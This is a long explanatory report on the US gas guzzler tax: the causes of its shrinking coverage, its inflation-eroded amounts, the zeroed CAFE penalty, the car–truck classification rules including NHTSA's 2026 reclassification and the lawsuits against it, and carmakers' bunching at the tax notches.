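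Light trucks offer a crude comparison, because they were exempt from the tax but went through the same oil shocks. If the tax had been a major cause of improvement, cars should have improved more than trucks. EPA's laboratory averages show the following changes up to 1986, the year the threshold reached 22.5 mpg:

| Starting year | Change in cars by 1986 | Change in light trucks by 1986 |
|---|---|---|
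| 1978 | 19.9 to 27.9 mpg (+40%) | 15.2 to 21.4 mpg (+41%) |
| 1980 | 23.5 to 27.9 mpg (+19%) | 18.6 to 21.4 mpg (+15%) |

Average fuel economy improved by almost the same percentage for cars and trucks since 1978, and slightly more for cars since 1980. Both results are consistent with the tax having a small effect on the average for cars, but a large effect would be hard to reconcile with the first. The comparison is weak, however, because trucks had their own CAFE standards and the kinds of trucks on sale changed.

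The tax doubled in 1991 without a clear effect on fuel economy. The average new car got 27.8 mpg in 1990, then 28.0, 27.6 and 28.2 in the next three years, which looks like ordinary variation. The number of taxed models also rose after the increase. The higher tax could still have been a deterrent, because taxed cars are too few to move the average much, and the end of the small-manufacturer rules could have hidden a decline in taxed models from larger companies.

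### CAFE, fuel prices and technology

CAFE and fuel prices are more likely explanations for the improvement up to 1986. Comparing the average car's fuel economy with the CAFE standard sometimes suggests which mattered more. In 1980 and 1981 the average was more than 3 mpg above the standard, which the law didn't require, so the second oil shock and its effect on buyers probably explain much of the difference. From 1983 to 1985 the average was slightly below the standard, so CAFE is more likely to have pushed companies to improve.

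This reasoning is only approximate because CAFE applies to each manufacturer separately. In 1980, a company that sold mostly large cars could struggle to meet the standard while one that sold small cars exceeded it easily.

Clearer evidence of the effect of fuel prices comes from 2006. Early in that model year, EPA used carmakers' sales projections to estimate an average of 24.6 mpg for cars and trucks together. Actual sales data later raised the estimate to 25.3 mpg. EPA attributed the increase to sustained higher gasoline prices, which had led people to buy more efficient vehicles than the companies expected. Buyers can thus raise the average within a single year, before carmakers have time to redesign their vehicles.

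Better technology reduces the tax's coverage only when carmakers have a reason to use it for fuel economy, such as a stricter standard or expensive gasoline. From 1986 to 2004, for example, engines improved but the average car's fuel economy stayed almost the same. This makes it hard to attribute a separate share of the fall in coverage to technology.

The tax doesn't apply to battery-electric cars, however inefficient they are. A buyer who chooses an electric sports car over a gasoline one may therefore reduce the number of cars taxed.

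### The move from cars to trucks

The move to light trucks is easier to measure, at least arithmetically. Cars made up 72 percent of new light vehicles in 1986 and 48 percent in 2004, according to EPA. If the same fraction of cars had owed the tax in both years, the share of all new vehicles that owed it would still have fallen by a third. Davis and Boundy put the car share at 23 percent for 2021, though they may classify some small SUVs differently than EPA did.

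The move to trucks also explains why the average for the whole fleet fell even though cars improved slightly. Between 1987 and 2004, the average for cars rose from 28.1 to 28.9 mpg, while the average for trucks fell from 21.6 to 20.8 and the combined average fell from 25.9 to 24.0. If trucks had kept their 1987 share of sales, the combined average in 2004 would have been about 26.1 mpg, slightly above its 1987 level.

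Many of the exempt vehicles would have been taxed if they had been classified as cars. In the data for 1999 to 2007, Sallee and Slemrod counted 3,236 light trucks with fuel economy ratings in the taxed range, more than five times the number of taxed cars. The exemption therefore kept many more models out of the tax in those years than any improvement in cars' fuel economy could have.

The arithmetic doesn't show how many taxed cars the shift to trucks removed, because that depends on what truck buyers would otherwise have bought. A family that bought an SUV instead of a large station wagon may have taken a taxable car off the market, but one that would otherwise have bought a small hatchback did not. If the first kind of switch was more common, the shift lowered coverage by more than the fall in car sales suggests.

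Researchers would need better data to divide the decline precisely among the tax, CAFE, fuel prices and the move to trucks. Sallee and Slemrod could reconstruct tax ratings for untaxed cars in only two periods, 1978 to 1983 and 1999 to 2007, because EPA's files for the years between lack the unrounded test results. Those missing years include the final rise in the threshold and the doubling of the tax amounts. The EPA files also contain no sales figures.

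Even complete records would leave the effect of the tax uncertain. It began nationwide during an oil crisis, while CAFE standards were rising, and there is no group of otherwise similar untaxed cars for comparison. The available figures suggest that, up to 2004, the move to trucks explains most of the loss of coverage among new vehicles as a whole, with little sign of any loss among cars. Since then, the large rise in fuel economy has probably also reduced the share of cars that owe the tax.

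## Tax amounts fixed in dollars

The dollar amounts of the gas guzzler tax go out of date for a different reason than its threshold does. As prices rise, a fixed amount becomes easier to pay, even if the same cars owe it. Congress can update the threshold and the amounts separately, and in 1990 it updated only the amounts.

### The 1990 increase

The U.S. Congress doubled the amounts in section 11216 of the *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990*, a law meant to reduce the federal deficit. The same law also raised the gasoline tax by five cents a gallon, raised the airline ticket tax from 8 to 10 percent and made a telephone tax permanent. Congress therefore probably wanted revenue from the guzzler tax at least as much as it wanted better fuel economy.

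The new amounts depended on the date of sale instead of the model year. A manufacturer owed $1,300 on a car rated at 18 mpg if it sold the car on December 31, 1990, and $2,600 if it sold the car a day later.

Some members of Congress also wanted to raise the threshold. Govinfo's *Motor Vehicles*, an index of that Congress's business, lists H.R. 4301, a bill to increase the fuel economy levels used for the tax. Raising the amounts was probably easier to pass because it affected only cars that were already taxed, while a higher threshold would have extended the tax to cars that had never been subject to it. Some interest in a further increase remained after the amounts rose. The Senate Finance Committee's *Technical Explanation of the Amendment to Title XIX of H.R. 776* lists S. 201, another bill to increase the tax, among those that a subcommittee considered in June 1991.

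The 1990 increase doubled the tax, which restored almost exactly the value it had in 1978, when Congress wrote the original amounts. The consumer price index averaged 65.2 in 1978 and 130.7 in 1990. Congress may not have intended the increase as an adjustment for inflation.

In 1978, Congress set the top tax for model year 1986 at $3,850. By 1986, that amount was worth only about $2,290 in 1978 dollars, so inflation had cut the real value of the highest tax by 40 percent before any carmaker owed it.

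### What the amounts are worth now

The Consumer Price Index averaged 136.2 in 1991, when the present tax amounts took effect. It reached 337.511 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so consumer prices are now about 2.48 times as high.

| Tax rating (mpg) | Tax since 1991 | Same value at 2026 prices | Today's tax in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5–22.5 | $1,000 | $2,480 | $400 |
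| 17.5–18.5 | $2,600 | $6,440 | $1,050 |
| 12.5–13.5 | $6,400 | $15,860 | $2,580 |
| Below 12.5 | $7,700 | $19,080 | $3,110 |

Each tax amount has lost about 60 percent of its value to inflation since 1990. By early 2021, prices had doubled, which canceled the 1990 increase. Prices have kept rising, so a manufacturer now pays less on a car, in real terms, than it would have paid in 1990 under the old schedule.

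Congress has indexed other amounts in the tax code for inflation. In 2003, it raised the limit on a deduction for business equipment, including vehicles, to $100,000 and indexed it for the next few years (Guenther 2005, *Tax Preferences for Sport Utility Vehicles (SUVs)*). The limit rose to $102,000 in 2004 without another vote.

### The tax as a share of a car's price

The tax has shrunk relative to the price of a new car. In 1991 the average new car cost roughly $16,000. The average new vehicle sold for $50,089 in August 2026, according to Kelley Blue Book data in KERA News' *Trump administration set to roll out lower fuel economy standards for cars*. The lowest tax, $1,000, has fallen from about 6 percent of the average price to 2 percent, and the highest from nearly half to 15 percent.

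This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the recent average includes pickups and SUVs. In NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars*, economist Sue Helper attributes much of the rise in prices to larger vehicles, extra equipment, tariffs and supply problems.

The average price is also a poor guide to the cars that owe the tax, because most of them are expensive, according to Sallee and Slemrod. The same 1990 law created a 10 percent luxury tax on the part of a car's price above $30,000 (about $74,000 today), which gives some idea of what counted as expensive at the time.

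Suppose a sports car rated at 18 mpg sells for $100,000 in 2026. The guzzler tax is $2,600, or 2.6 percent of the price. In 1991, a car with the same inflation-adjusted price would have cost about $40,400, and the same $2,600 tax would have been 6.4 percent of the price. The buyer would also have paid about $1,040 in luxury tax.

An extra 2.6 percent probably doesn't discourage many people shopping for a $100,000 car. It may matter more to the manufacturer, because the tax on sales of 5,000 cars a year would come to $13 million, which could pay for a good deal of engineering. So the tax can still influence car design after it has largely stopped influencing buyers.

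### The charge per extra gallon

Comparing the tax with the fuel it is meant to save helps show whether the original amounts were reasonable, since neither inflation nor car prices can show this.

A car that gets 12.5 mpg burns 12,000 gallons over 150,000 miles. A car that gets 22.5 mpg burns 6,667. The less efficient car therefore uses 5,333 extra gallons, and its manufacturer pays $6,400, which is $1.20 for each extra gallon. The same calculation gives different results at other ratings:

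| Tax rating (mpg) | Extra gallons compared with 22.5 mpg | Tax | Tax per extra gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 310 | $1,000 | $3.23 |
| 18.5 | 1,441 | $2,100 | $1.46 |
| 15.5 | 3,011 | $3,700 | $1.23 |
| 12.5 | 5,333 | $6,400 | $1.20 |
| 10.0 | 8,333 | $7,700 | $0.92 |

The tax per extra gallon is highest just below the threshold, because even a tiny shortfall costs $1,000. It is around $1.20 for most of the schedule. Below 12.5 mpg it falls again, because the tax stays at $7,700 however much fuel the car burns, so the least efficient cars are taxed the least per extra gallon.

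Two simplifications in this calculation roughly cancel out. If both cars get 78 percent of their tax rating in real driving, the 12.5 mpg car burns about 6,800 extra gallons and the charge falls to 94 cents. But the manufacturer pays the tax at the start, while the driver burns the fuel over many years. If the car covers 10,000 miles a year for 15 years and future gallons are discounted by 3 percent a year, the charge rises by about a quarter. With both corrections, it is $1.18.

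In 1991, when gasoline cost about $1.15 a gallon, the tax roughly doubled the cost of the extra fuel. NPR reports a national average close to $4.50 in September 2026. At that price, the owner of the 12.5 mpg car would spend $24,000 on the extra gallons, and the tax would add a little over 25% to that. The price of fuel is now a much stronger reason to choose an efficient car than the tax is.

### Was the tax too low?

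Guenther sees two purposes in the tax. The first is to encourage companies to make and sell efficient cars, and the second is to make manufacturers bear some of the cost that inefficient cars impose on others, mainly through air pollution. The amounts could be too small for the first purpose and still be about right for the second.

Estimates of climate damage give a rough standard for the second. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. In 2021 a federal working group valued the damage from each metric ton at $51, and in 2023 EPA valued it at $190. In 2026 prices, these estimates come to about 59 cents and $2.20 a gallon. Including smog and the risks of depending on oil would raise them somewhat. Traffic jams and crashes also cause harm, but they depend mostly on how far people drive, so they are not a good reason to tax low fuel economy.

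The original charge of $1.20 in 1991 is worth $2.97 at 2026 prices, which is more than either estimate. The present $1.20 is between them. By this standard, the tax was fairly high for the cars it covered when Congress last raised it, and inflation has brought it within the range of plausible estimates. (Nobody in Congress had these estimates in 1990, and the range is wide enough that someone could reasonably argue for a higher or lower amount.)

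The larger problem is that vehicles that don't owe the tax burn almost all gasoline. Over 150,000 miles, a car rated at 23 mpg burns about 6,500 gallons and a pickup rated at 15 mpg burns 10,000, but their manufacturers pay no gas guzzler tax on either. Drivers do pay the federal gasoline tax, but it is only 18.4 cents a gallon, another fixed amount, which Congress hasn't changed since 1993.

The tax covered too few vehicles, and adjusting it for inflation would not have fixed that. It would only have raised an already substantial charge on a small group of mostly expensive cars. The case for higher amounts is stronger if the goal is to deter companies from building such cars, because a charge that shrinks relative to a car's price is a weaker deterrent. Even then, there is little evidence that inflation did harm. Guenther reports that receipts rose from $53 million in fiscal year 1996 to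 $127 million in 2003. The declining value of the tax could explain the increase, but so could a shift in taste toward fast, expensive cars.

### The CAFE penalty

The penalty for missing CAFE standards also began as a fixed dollar amount. Under the original law, a company paid $5 per vehicle sold for each tenth of a mile per gallon its average fell below the standard. For example, a company that sold 100,000 cars and missed the standard by 1 mpg owed $5 million.

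The penalty lost value for the same reason as the guzzler tax. By 2015 the government had raised it only once, to $5.50 in 1997. Congress then ordered agencies across the government to bring their civil penalties up to date and adjust them for inflation every year. The order applied only to penalties, so it didn't cover the guzzler tax.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs CAFE, raised the rate to $14 in 2016. Fully adjusting for inflation since 1975 would have raised it to about $22, but Congress had capped the catch-up increase at 150 percent. The company in the example would now owe $14 million.

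Carmakers objected, and the dispute lasted six years. NHTSA first postponed the higher rate to model year 2019. Under the Trump administration, it then suspended the increase indefinitely, but a federal appeals court struck down the suspension in 2018. In 2019 NHTSA argued instead that the CAFE rate was not the kind of penalty Congress had told agencies to adjust, and went back to $5.50. The same court rejected that argument in 2020. NHTSA postponed the increase again in January 2021, then restored the $14 rate in 2022, under the Biden administration, starting with model year 2019.

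Indexing was supposed to make such decisions routine. In this case it moved the argument from Congress to the agency and the courts, where opponents could delay the increase but not get rid of it.

In July 2025, Congress set the penalty rate at zero in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. The change also applied to earlier model years for which NHTSA had not yet sent companies a penalty notice. Congress didn't need to repeal the annual inflation adjustment, because a percentage increase on zero is still zero.

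The CAFE standards remain, but NPR reports that in September 2026 NHTSA relaxed them to a projected average of 34.9 mpg for model year 2031, down from 50.4 mpg under the Biden-era rules. A company that misses even the lower standard owes no fine. A later administration could tighten the standards, but it would need Congress to restore the fine.

Congress also phased out the luxury tax of 1990, which expired after 2002, even though it had indexed the tax's $30,000 starting price in 1993. Indexing can keep a charge from losing value, but it doesn't prevent a legislature from ending the charge.

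### The remaining federal charge

The gas guzzler tax now appears to be the only federal charge that depends directly on a new car's low fuel economy. The gasoline tax applies to fuel, and EPA's emissions rules apply to pollutants. The government's main reward for buying an efficient car was a tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric vehicles, which the Trump administration ended, according to KERA News.

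The tax itself is still in force. A version of the U.S. Code published after the July 2025 law lists no amendment to section 4064 since 2005. In an August 2026 copy of the eCFR, EPA's labeling rule still requires a notice of the tax on the window sticker.

When Congress rewrote large parts of the tax code in 2025, it could have repealed the guzzler tax along with the CAFE penalty. The guzzler tax may have survived because few companies had much reason to fight it. CAFE penalties threatened manufacturers that sold large numbers of trucks and SUVs, while the guzzler tax adds a few thousand dollars to cars that are mostly expensive already. If so, the tax's declining value may have helped preserve it.

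## The line between cars and light trucks

The gas guzzler tax applies only to vehicles that meet the definition of "automobile" in section 4064. That definition depends partly on weight and partly on Transportation Department rules as they stood on November 9, 1978, the day President Carter signed the tax into law. Congress therefore fixed the category of taxable vehicles as well as the threshold, and most new vehicles now fall outside that category.

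### The weight limit and the date

For this tax, an automobile is a four-wheeled road vehicle "rated at 6,000 pounds unloaded gross vehicle weight or less". The phrase is nearly contradictory, because gross vehicle weight ordinarily includes the passengers and cargo a vehicle can carry. Congress added the word "unloaded" in a 1986 amendment. A sedan that weighs 5,200 pounds empty and 6,200 pounds fully loaded was too heavy to be taxed under the original 1978 wording, but is taxable now.

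Few cars weigh more than 6,000 pounds empty, so the weight limit mostly excludes large pickups and SUVs. Nearly all of those are also exempt for another reason.

The other reason is that section 4064 excludes any vehicle that the 1978 rules treated as a "nonpassenger automobile", the legal term for what most people call a light truck. Those rules are in part 523 of the Transportation Department's regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicle Classification* (2016) bases part 523 on the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act, which section 4064 originally cited. Congress updated that citation in 1994 but did not change the wording about the date.

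### What counted as a truck in 1978

NHTSA wrote the rules in 1977 to separate cars from trucks for CAFE. The CAFE law gave it a starting point, which a notice in the Federal Register (2025) summarizes. A passenger automobile is a vehicle made primarily to transport no more than ten people. A vehicle is not a passenger automobile if it has a significant feature designed for off-highway use and either has four-wheel drive or is rated at more than 6,000 pounds. (This 6,000 pounds is a loaded weight, unlike the one in the tax.)

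NHTSA turned this into two tests, and a vehicle had to pass only one of them. The cargo test had several options. A vehicle passed if it could do any of these things:

- carry more than ten people
- provide temporary living quarters, as a camper does
- carry goods on an open bed
- hold more cargo than passengers, by volume
- offer a flat cargo floor once the owner took out the rear seats, either with fittings the manufacturer had installed or with simple tools

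A pickup qualified as a light truck because of its open bed, and a cargo van because it had more room for cargo than for passengers. Passenger vans, and later minivans and many SUVs, qualified because their seats could be removed to leave a flat cargo floor. The eCFR still includes the seat-removal rule for vehicles built before model year 2012, with screwdrivers and wrenches as examples of the simple tools that could be used.

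The off-road test required either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight above 6,000 pounds, plus at least four of five measurements:

| Measurement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Approach angle (the steepest slope the front end can meet without scraping) | 28 degrees |
| Departure angle (the same for the rear end) | 20 degrees |
| Breakover angle (the sharpest hump the middle can clear) | 14 degrees |
| Running clearance (ground to the lowest part of the body) | 20 centimeters |
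| Clearance under the front and rear axles | 18 centimeters |

A Jeep built for rough ground passes the off-road test easily. A crossover, an SUV built on the structure of a car, usually has a long, low nose and may miss the 28-degree approach angle. It can still qualify on the other four measurements if it has all-wheel drive. A front-wheel-drive version rated at 6,000 pounds or less fails the test and has to qualify through its cargo space.

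In 2006 NHTSA replaced the removable-seat test in its CAFE rules with one that requires at least three rows of seats and allows seats that fold into the floor. The tax still depends on the old wording, which mentions only removing seats. A front-wheel-drive crossover with three rows of folding seats can therefore be a truck for CAFE and arguably a car for the tax. This rarely matters, because such vehicles usually rate well above 22.5 mpg.

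### Why Congress left trucks out

The 1978 conference report adopts the exemption without giving a reason for it. EPA explains that pickups, minivans and SUVs "were not widely available in 1978 and were rarely used for non-commercial purposes".

Rarity is a good explanation for the treatment of SUVs and minivans. SUVs were about 2 percent of new vehicles in model year 1975, according to EPA, and Chrysler didn't sell its first minivan until model year 1984. Rarity is a weaker explanation for pickups. Light trucks, most of them pickups, made up 23 percent of new vehicles in model year 1978, so nobody in Congress could have thought pickups were rare. Many members probably saw them as work vehicles for farmers and builders and didn't want to tax them.

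Light trucks were a minority of new vehicles when Congress made the exception for them in 1978, but they are now the majority. Davis and Boundy put the car share at 23 percent for 2021, which leaves 77 percent for light trucks, and the truck share has probably passed 80 percent since then. The truck share is lower under NHTSA's definitions, a little over 60 percent in recent model years, because they have counted many two-wheel-drive SUVs as cars since 2011.

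### Two Maybachs

Jalopnik's *The Mercedes-Maybach S680 And GLS Both Get 15 MPG* compares two vehicles from Mercedes's luxury brand Maybach: the S680, a long sedan with a twelve-cylinder engine, and the GLS 600, an SUV with a hybridized V8. The sedan is taxed and the SUV is exempt, although both have a 2026 label rating of 15 mpg. At that rating, each would use about 10,000 gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles. The GLS emits 18 grams less carbon dioxide per mile, a difference of around 3 percent.

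Jalopnik gives the tax on the S680 as $4,500, but this is probably too high. The figure comes from looking up the label's fuel economy rating in the tax table, and the rating used for the tax is higher than the one on the label.

We can estimate the sedan's tax rating by running the label equations backward. A label of 15 mpg covers unrounded values from 14.5 to 15.5. If the sedan's highway result is about one and a half times its city result, that range corresponds to a tax rating between 18.6 and 20.0 mpg. The tax is $2,100 up to 19.4 mpg and $1,700 above that, so $2,100 is the best guess. The estimate could be off by one tax band if Mercedes used the full five-cycle method for the label instead of the shortcut.

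A tax of $2,100 is about 1 percent of the S680's base price of more than $211,000, so it is unlikely to lead many buyers to choose the SUV instead. The pair is stronger evidence that the line is arbitrary than that it changes what people buy. The two vehicles come from the same company, burn the same fuel and carry much the same passengers, and neither is likely to be used for hauling cargo.

### Limousines in and out

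Congress has changed the category's definition for one kind of car, the stretch limousine. A limousine builder typically buys a finished sedan, cuts it in half and welds in a longer middle section. The result is heavier and burns more fuel than the original.

In 1986 Congress excused small workshops from the tax if they only lengthened existing cars. In 1990 it repealed that exception and made any lengthening count as manufacture. It also removed the weight limit for limousines, since a car stretched far enough would otherwise have escaped the tax by passing 6,000 pounds. The lengthening rule refers to section 6416, which gives credits for tax already paid on goods that a second manufacturer works on. This reference is presumably meant to keep a workshop from paying the full tax on top of what the original carmaker paid.

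A highway bill restored the weight limit for limousines from October 1, 2005, but the lengthening rule stayed. The limit makes little sense as a way to save fuel, because a workshop that builds a 5,900-pound limousine rated at 15 mpg owes $4,500 (less any credit) but would owe nothing if it made the car 200 pounds heavier.

Even between 1991 and 2005, a limousine stretched from an SUV was exempt at any weight if it still passed one of the 1978 truck tests, because the 1990 amendment lifted only the weight limit.

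A few thousand limousines a year had little effect on national fuel use, but Congress adjusted the boundary of the tax for this small industry during the same years in which millions of families began to drive exempt SUVs.

### Did the exemption push buyers toward trucks?

The tax on cars could have pushed buyers into trucks, or the exemption could have kept trucks cheaper than they would have been if the tax had covered both.

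The first effect was probably small. Sallee and Slemrod found that the taxed cars were mostly expensive models with low sales. A family that replaced its station wagon with an SUV in 1995 was usually not avoiding the tax, because ordinary large wagons were by then rated above 22.5 mpg. The threshold may have helped push less efficient wagons off the market before that, but so did CAFE.

The second effect could have been larger. If light trucks had been taxed an average of $1,700 in 2004, the tax would have been about 6 percent of a $28,000 price. If each 1 percent increase in price had cut truck sales by 1 to 2 percent, and all the lost buyers had chosen cars, the truck share would have been 3 to 6 percentage points lower. The actual share rose by 24 points between 1986 and 2004. The tax, price and buyer responses are assumptions, and carmakers would have made some trucks more efficient to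 reduce the tax. Still, it is hard to conclude from estimates like these that the exemption was the main cause of the increase.

#### Separate CAFE standards

CAFE also treated trucks more leniently, and its effect on a manufacturer can be compared directly with that of the tax. From 1996 to 2004 the standard was 27.5 mpg for a company's cars and 20.7 mpg for its trucks. Take a company whose averages are exactly at those standards, and which adds one more vehicle to its fleet. At the fine of $55 per vehicle for each mpg of shortfall, the extra vehicle costs the company approximately:

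CAFE cost = $55 × (standard² / vehicle's mpg − standard)

The square appears because CAFE averages fuel use, not miles per gallon. A vehicle that gets 20 mpg costs the company about $567 if it counts as a car and $40 if it counts as a truck, so truck status is worth about $530. The table compares this with the guzzler tax that truck status avoids:

| Vehicle's mpg | Guzzler tax avoided as a truck | CAFE cost avoided as a truck |
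|---|---|---|
| 18 | $2,600 | $630 |
| 20 | $1,700 | $530 |
| 24 | $0 | $380 |

The guzzler exemption was worth several times more than the CAFE advantage for vehicles below 22.5 mpg, but it was worth nothing above that threshold, where only CAFE rewarded truck status. The CAFE column is probably too low for the large American carmakers, which generally changed their vehicles to meet the standards rather than pay the fine.

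The known cases of redesign were more likely responses to CAFE than to the guzzler tax. Chrysler gave the PT Cruiser, a small hatchback launched in 2000, removable rear seats and a flat load floor so that it would count as a truck. Subaru raised its Outback wagon for model year 2005 to pass the off-road test. Both vehicles were rated above 22.5 mpg, so neither would have owed the guzzler tax as a car.

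The Trump administration and some of its critics agree that the truck category distorted vehicle designs. The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* quotes the Transportation Department's view that the old classes discouraged hatchbacks, wagons and other smaller vehicles, and that manufacturers added equipment to influence how vehicles were classified. Streetsblog USA, a site that campaigns for safer streets, opposes much of the administration's policy but makes the same complaint about removable seats and oddly shaped front ends. Both are describing CAFE, and neither claims that the guzzler tax caused these design choices.

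#### The truck tariff, profits and taste

Streetsblog USA also points to the "chicken tax", a 25 percent tariff on imported light trucks that grew out of a trade dispute over poultry in the early 1960s. The tariff protected American pickups from foreign competition, which gave domestic companies a reason to concentrate on them. But it can't account for most SUVs. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that even the two-door Nissan Pathfinder was a passenger vehicle for customs purposes, subject to a 2.5 percent tariff, though it could still be a truck for CAFE and the guzzler tax. The timing is also wrong, because trucks were still less than a quarter of the market fifteen years after the tariff began.

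Profit is a more convincing motive. Streetsblog USA cites press estimates of $15,000 or more in profit on a full-size truck and perhaps $1,500 on a basic hatchback. It counts only eight sedans among the 117 or so new models with final assembly in the United States as of April 2026. These figures don't show whether trucks are profitable because of the tariff and the lenient rules or because buyers will pay more for them.

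The tax code gave business buyers another reason to choose heavy vehicles. SUVs with a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds are exempt from the depreciation limits on company cars. Guenther describes how this exemption let owners write off much of the price in the first year. Congress reduced the benefit for SUVs in 2004.

Fuel prices match the timing of changes in the truck share better than the exemption does. In model year 1980, when gasoline was expensive and the guzzler tax was new, the share fell from 22 percent to under 17. It then climbed through the years of cheap gasoline after 1986. The exemption was in force the whole time, so it can't explain why the share fell and then rose, although it became more valuable as Congress raised the threshold and the tax amounts.

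Light trucks have also kept most of the American market with gasoline at around $4.50 a gallon, which suggests that buyers want height, space and all-wheel drive for their own sake. SUVs now make up around half of new car sales in Europe, which has no such exemption. In Canada, whose own guzzler levy covers SUVs, light trucks are at least as popular as in the United States.

This evidence suggests that the exemption added modestly to the rise of trucks, mainly by holding down the prices of the least fuel-efficient SUVs in the 1990s and early 2000s. CAFE's separate standards for cars and light trucks probably had more influence on vehicle design, and cheap fuel and consumer taste had more influence on what people bought. The exemption did much more to weaken the tax itself, because it excluded most of the vehicles the tax might have affected.

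### The reclassification of 2026

NHTSA has now redrawn its own line between cars and trucks. Its administrator signed NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) on September 25, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 30. Besides cutting the CAFE standards, it changes both tests for trucks from model year 2030. According to the National Law Review, which summarizes the rule for lawyers and companies:

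- A vehicle no longer counts as a truck because it has three rows of seats.
- A new cargo criterion uses a "work factor". (In the existing rules for heavy pickups, a work factor combines payload and towing capacity.)
- The off-road test drops axle clearance and requires all four of the other measurements.

The change to the off-road test is a serious obstacle for crossovers. A crossover that misses the approach angle minimum can still pass today by meeting the other four, but from 2030 it must meet all five. A vehicle that can't tow or carry much is unlikely to qualify under the new cargo criterion instead.

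NHTSA expects many crossovers, minivans and SUVs to move into the car fleet. Its projected standards for 2031 average 40.2 mpg for cars, 26.4 for trucks and 34.9 for all new vehicles. As harmonic averages, these figures imply a car share of about 71 percent. The equivalent figures for the old rule, 65.8, 45.4 and 49.3 mpg, imply a car share of only about 26 percent. Streetsblog USA reports a similar jump, from 30 to 70 percent, but overstates the change by describing every SUV and pickup as reclassified, since nearly three in ten new vehicles would still be trucks.

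The move also explains why the new standard for trucks falls by 14.4 percent in 2030. The efficient crossovers leave the truck fleet, and the pickups and large SUVs remain.

NHTSA first planned the change for model year 2028 but delayed it to give manufacturers time. The Transportation Department promised to remove "a market distortion that existed for decades" when it announced the proposal in *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveil New “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* (2025). The new classes will probably reduce the reward for designing a car to qualify as a truck, but that reward is already small because Congress has set the fine for missing CAFE standards at zero.

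#### The lawsuits

Opponents sued within days of the rule's publication. The Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026) reports that California and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities filed in the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. The Natural Resources Defense Council filed in the Second Circuit in New York. A third group also challenged the rule; it represents environmental and consumer organizations, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026).

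Their main argument is that the CAFE law requires the "maximum feasible" standard. California says the new standards are below the fuel economy that new vehicles achieved in 2021. It also objects that NHTSA ignored existing electric vehicles when it calculated what carmakers could achieve, but NHTSA replies that the law forbids it to count them. The industry has sided with the agency. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, told the First Circuit in November that carmakers need "certainty and stability in the standards" (Shepardson, 2026, *Automakers back Trump administration’s rollback of US fuel economy rules*).

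The plaintiffs have publicly criticized the level of the standards and the treatment of electric vehicles, but not the new line between cars and trucks. If a court strikes down the whole rule, though, the old classes would return along with the old standards.

### Whether the new classes reach the tax

The text of section 4064 strongly suggests that a crossover rated below 22.5 mpg won't become subject to the guzzler tax just because NHTSA treats it as a car from 2030. Whether the section covers it as a car depends on how the rules in effect in November 1978 treated such a vehicle, and a 2026 rule can't change that. NHTSA's rule amends only Transportation Department regulations, and the department doesn't administer the tax.

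EPA's regulations leave some doubt about which vehicles the tax covers. EPA's section on the tax applies to "passenger automobiles", and its general fuel economy definitions take that term's meaning from the Transportation Department's current rules. Many crossovers will therefore become passenger automobiles under EPA's regulations in 2030. But the section on the tax excludes vehicles that federal law exempts from it, so the 1978 test still applies. Even without that clause, an EPA regulation could not extend a tax to vehicles that Congress excluded.

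There is also a precedent from model year 2011, when NHTSA moved many two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car class. Ten years later, EPA still told the public on its web page that the tax doesn't cover SUVs. This precedent is only modest support, because most of those SUVs were efficient enough to owe no tax anyway.

No court appears to have decided the question, and part of it is open. A manufacturer can now treat an SUV's status as a truck under CAFE as a convenient sign that it is exempt from the tax. From 2030, the manufacturer may have to show the IRS that the SUV would have passed a test from 1977. That is easy for a model with all-wheel drive and enough ground clearance, but harder for one that relies on its cargo space, because someone would have to decide whether a seat that folds into the floor is equivalent to one the owner can unbolt. Section 4064 has always required the old test,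 so the problem predates the 2026 rule, but the rule may make it harder to ignore.

Little money depends on the answer. A vehicle's tax rating falls below the 22.5 mpg threshold only if its label rating is roughly 17 mpg or less. Most of the crossovers and minivans that NHTSA is reclassifying do much better than that, and most full-size pickups will stay trucks under any definition. If the IRS or a court ever read the law differently, the vehicles most likely to owe the tax would be fast luxury SUVs that sit too low to pass the new off-road test.

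## How carmakers respond to the steps in the schedule

The gas guzzler tax rises in eleven steps, or notches. A carmaker whose car falls just short of a step can save hundreds of dollars per car with a tiny improvement in fuel economy. If carmakers do this, ratings should pile up just on the favorable side of each step, a pattern called *bunching*. Sallee and Slemrod found bunching in three decades of ratings, first in their 2010 working paper and then in a 2012 journal article.

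### Notches and smooth rates

Under a smooth schedule, unlike one with notches, two cars with nearly equal ratings owe nearly equal tax. A schedule can also have a *kink*, where the tax starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. American income tax brackets create kinks, because each higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's threshold. In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) estimates from experience that at least half of undergraduates starting a public finance class believe the brackets create notches.

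Two cars rated at 14.5 and 14.4 mpg illustrate a notch. The tax is $4,500 on the first and $5,400 on the second. Over 150,000 miles, the second car burns about 72 more gallons than the first, so its manufacturer pays roughly $12.50 in additional tax for each extra gallon. A third car, rated at 13.5 mpg, burns 694 more gallons than the second over the same distance, but its manufacturer pays no additional tax because the tax on it is also $5,400.

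The charge for the last tenth of a mile per gallon varies from step to step:

| Improvement in rating (mpg) | Tax saved | Gallons saved over 150,000 miles | Tax saved per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 to 22.5 | $1,000 | 30 | $33.60 |
| 21.4 to 21.5 | $300 | 33 | $9.20 |
| 18.4 to 18.5 | $500 | 44 | $11.35 |
| 14.4 to 14.5 | $900 | 72 | $12.53 |
| 12.4 to 12.5 | $1,300 | 97 | $13.43 |

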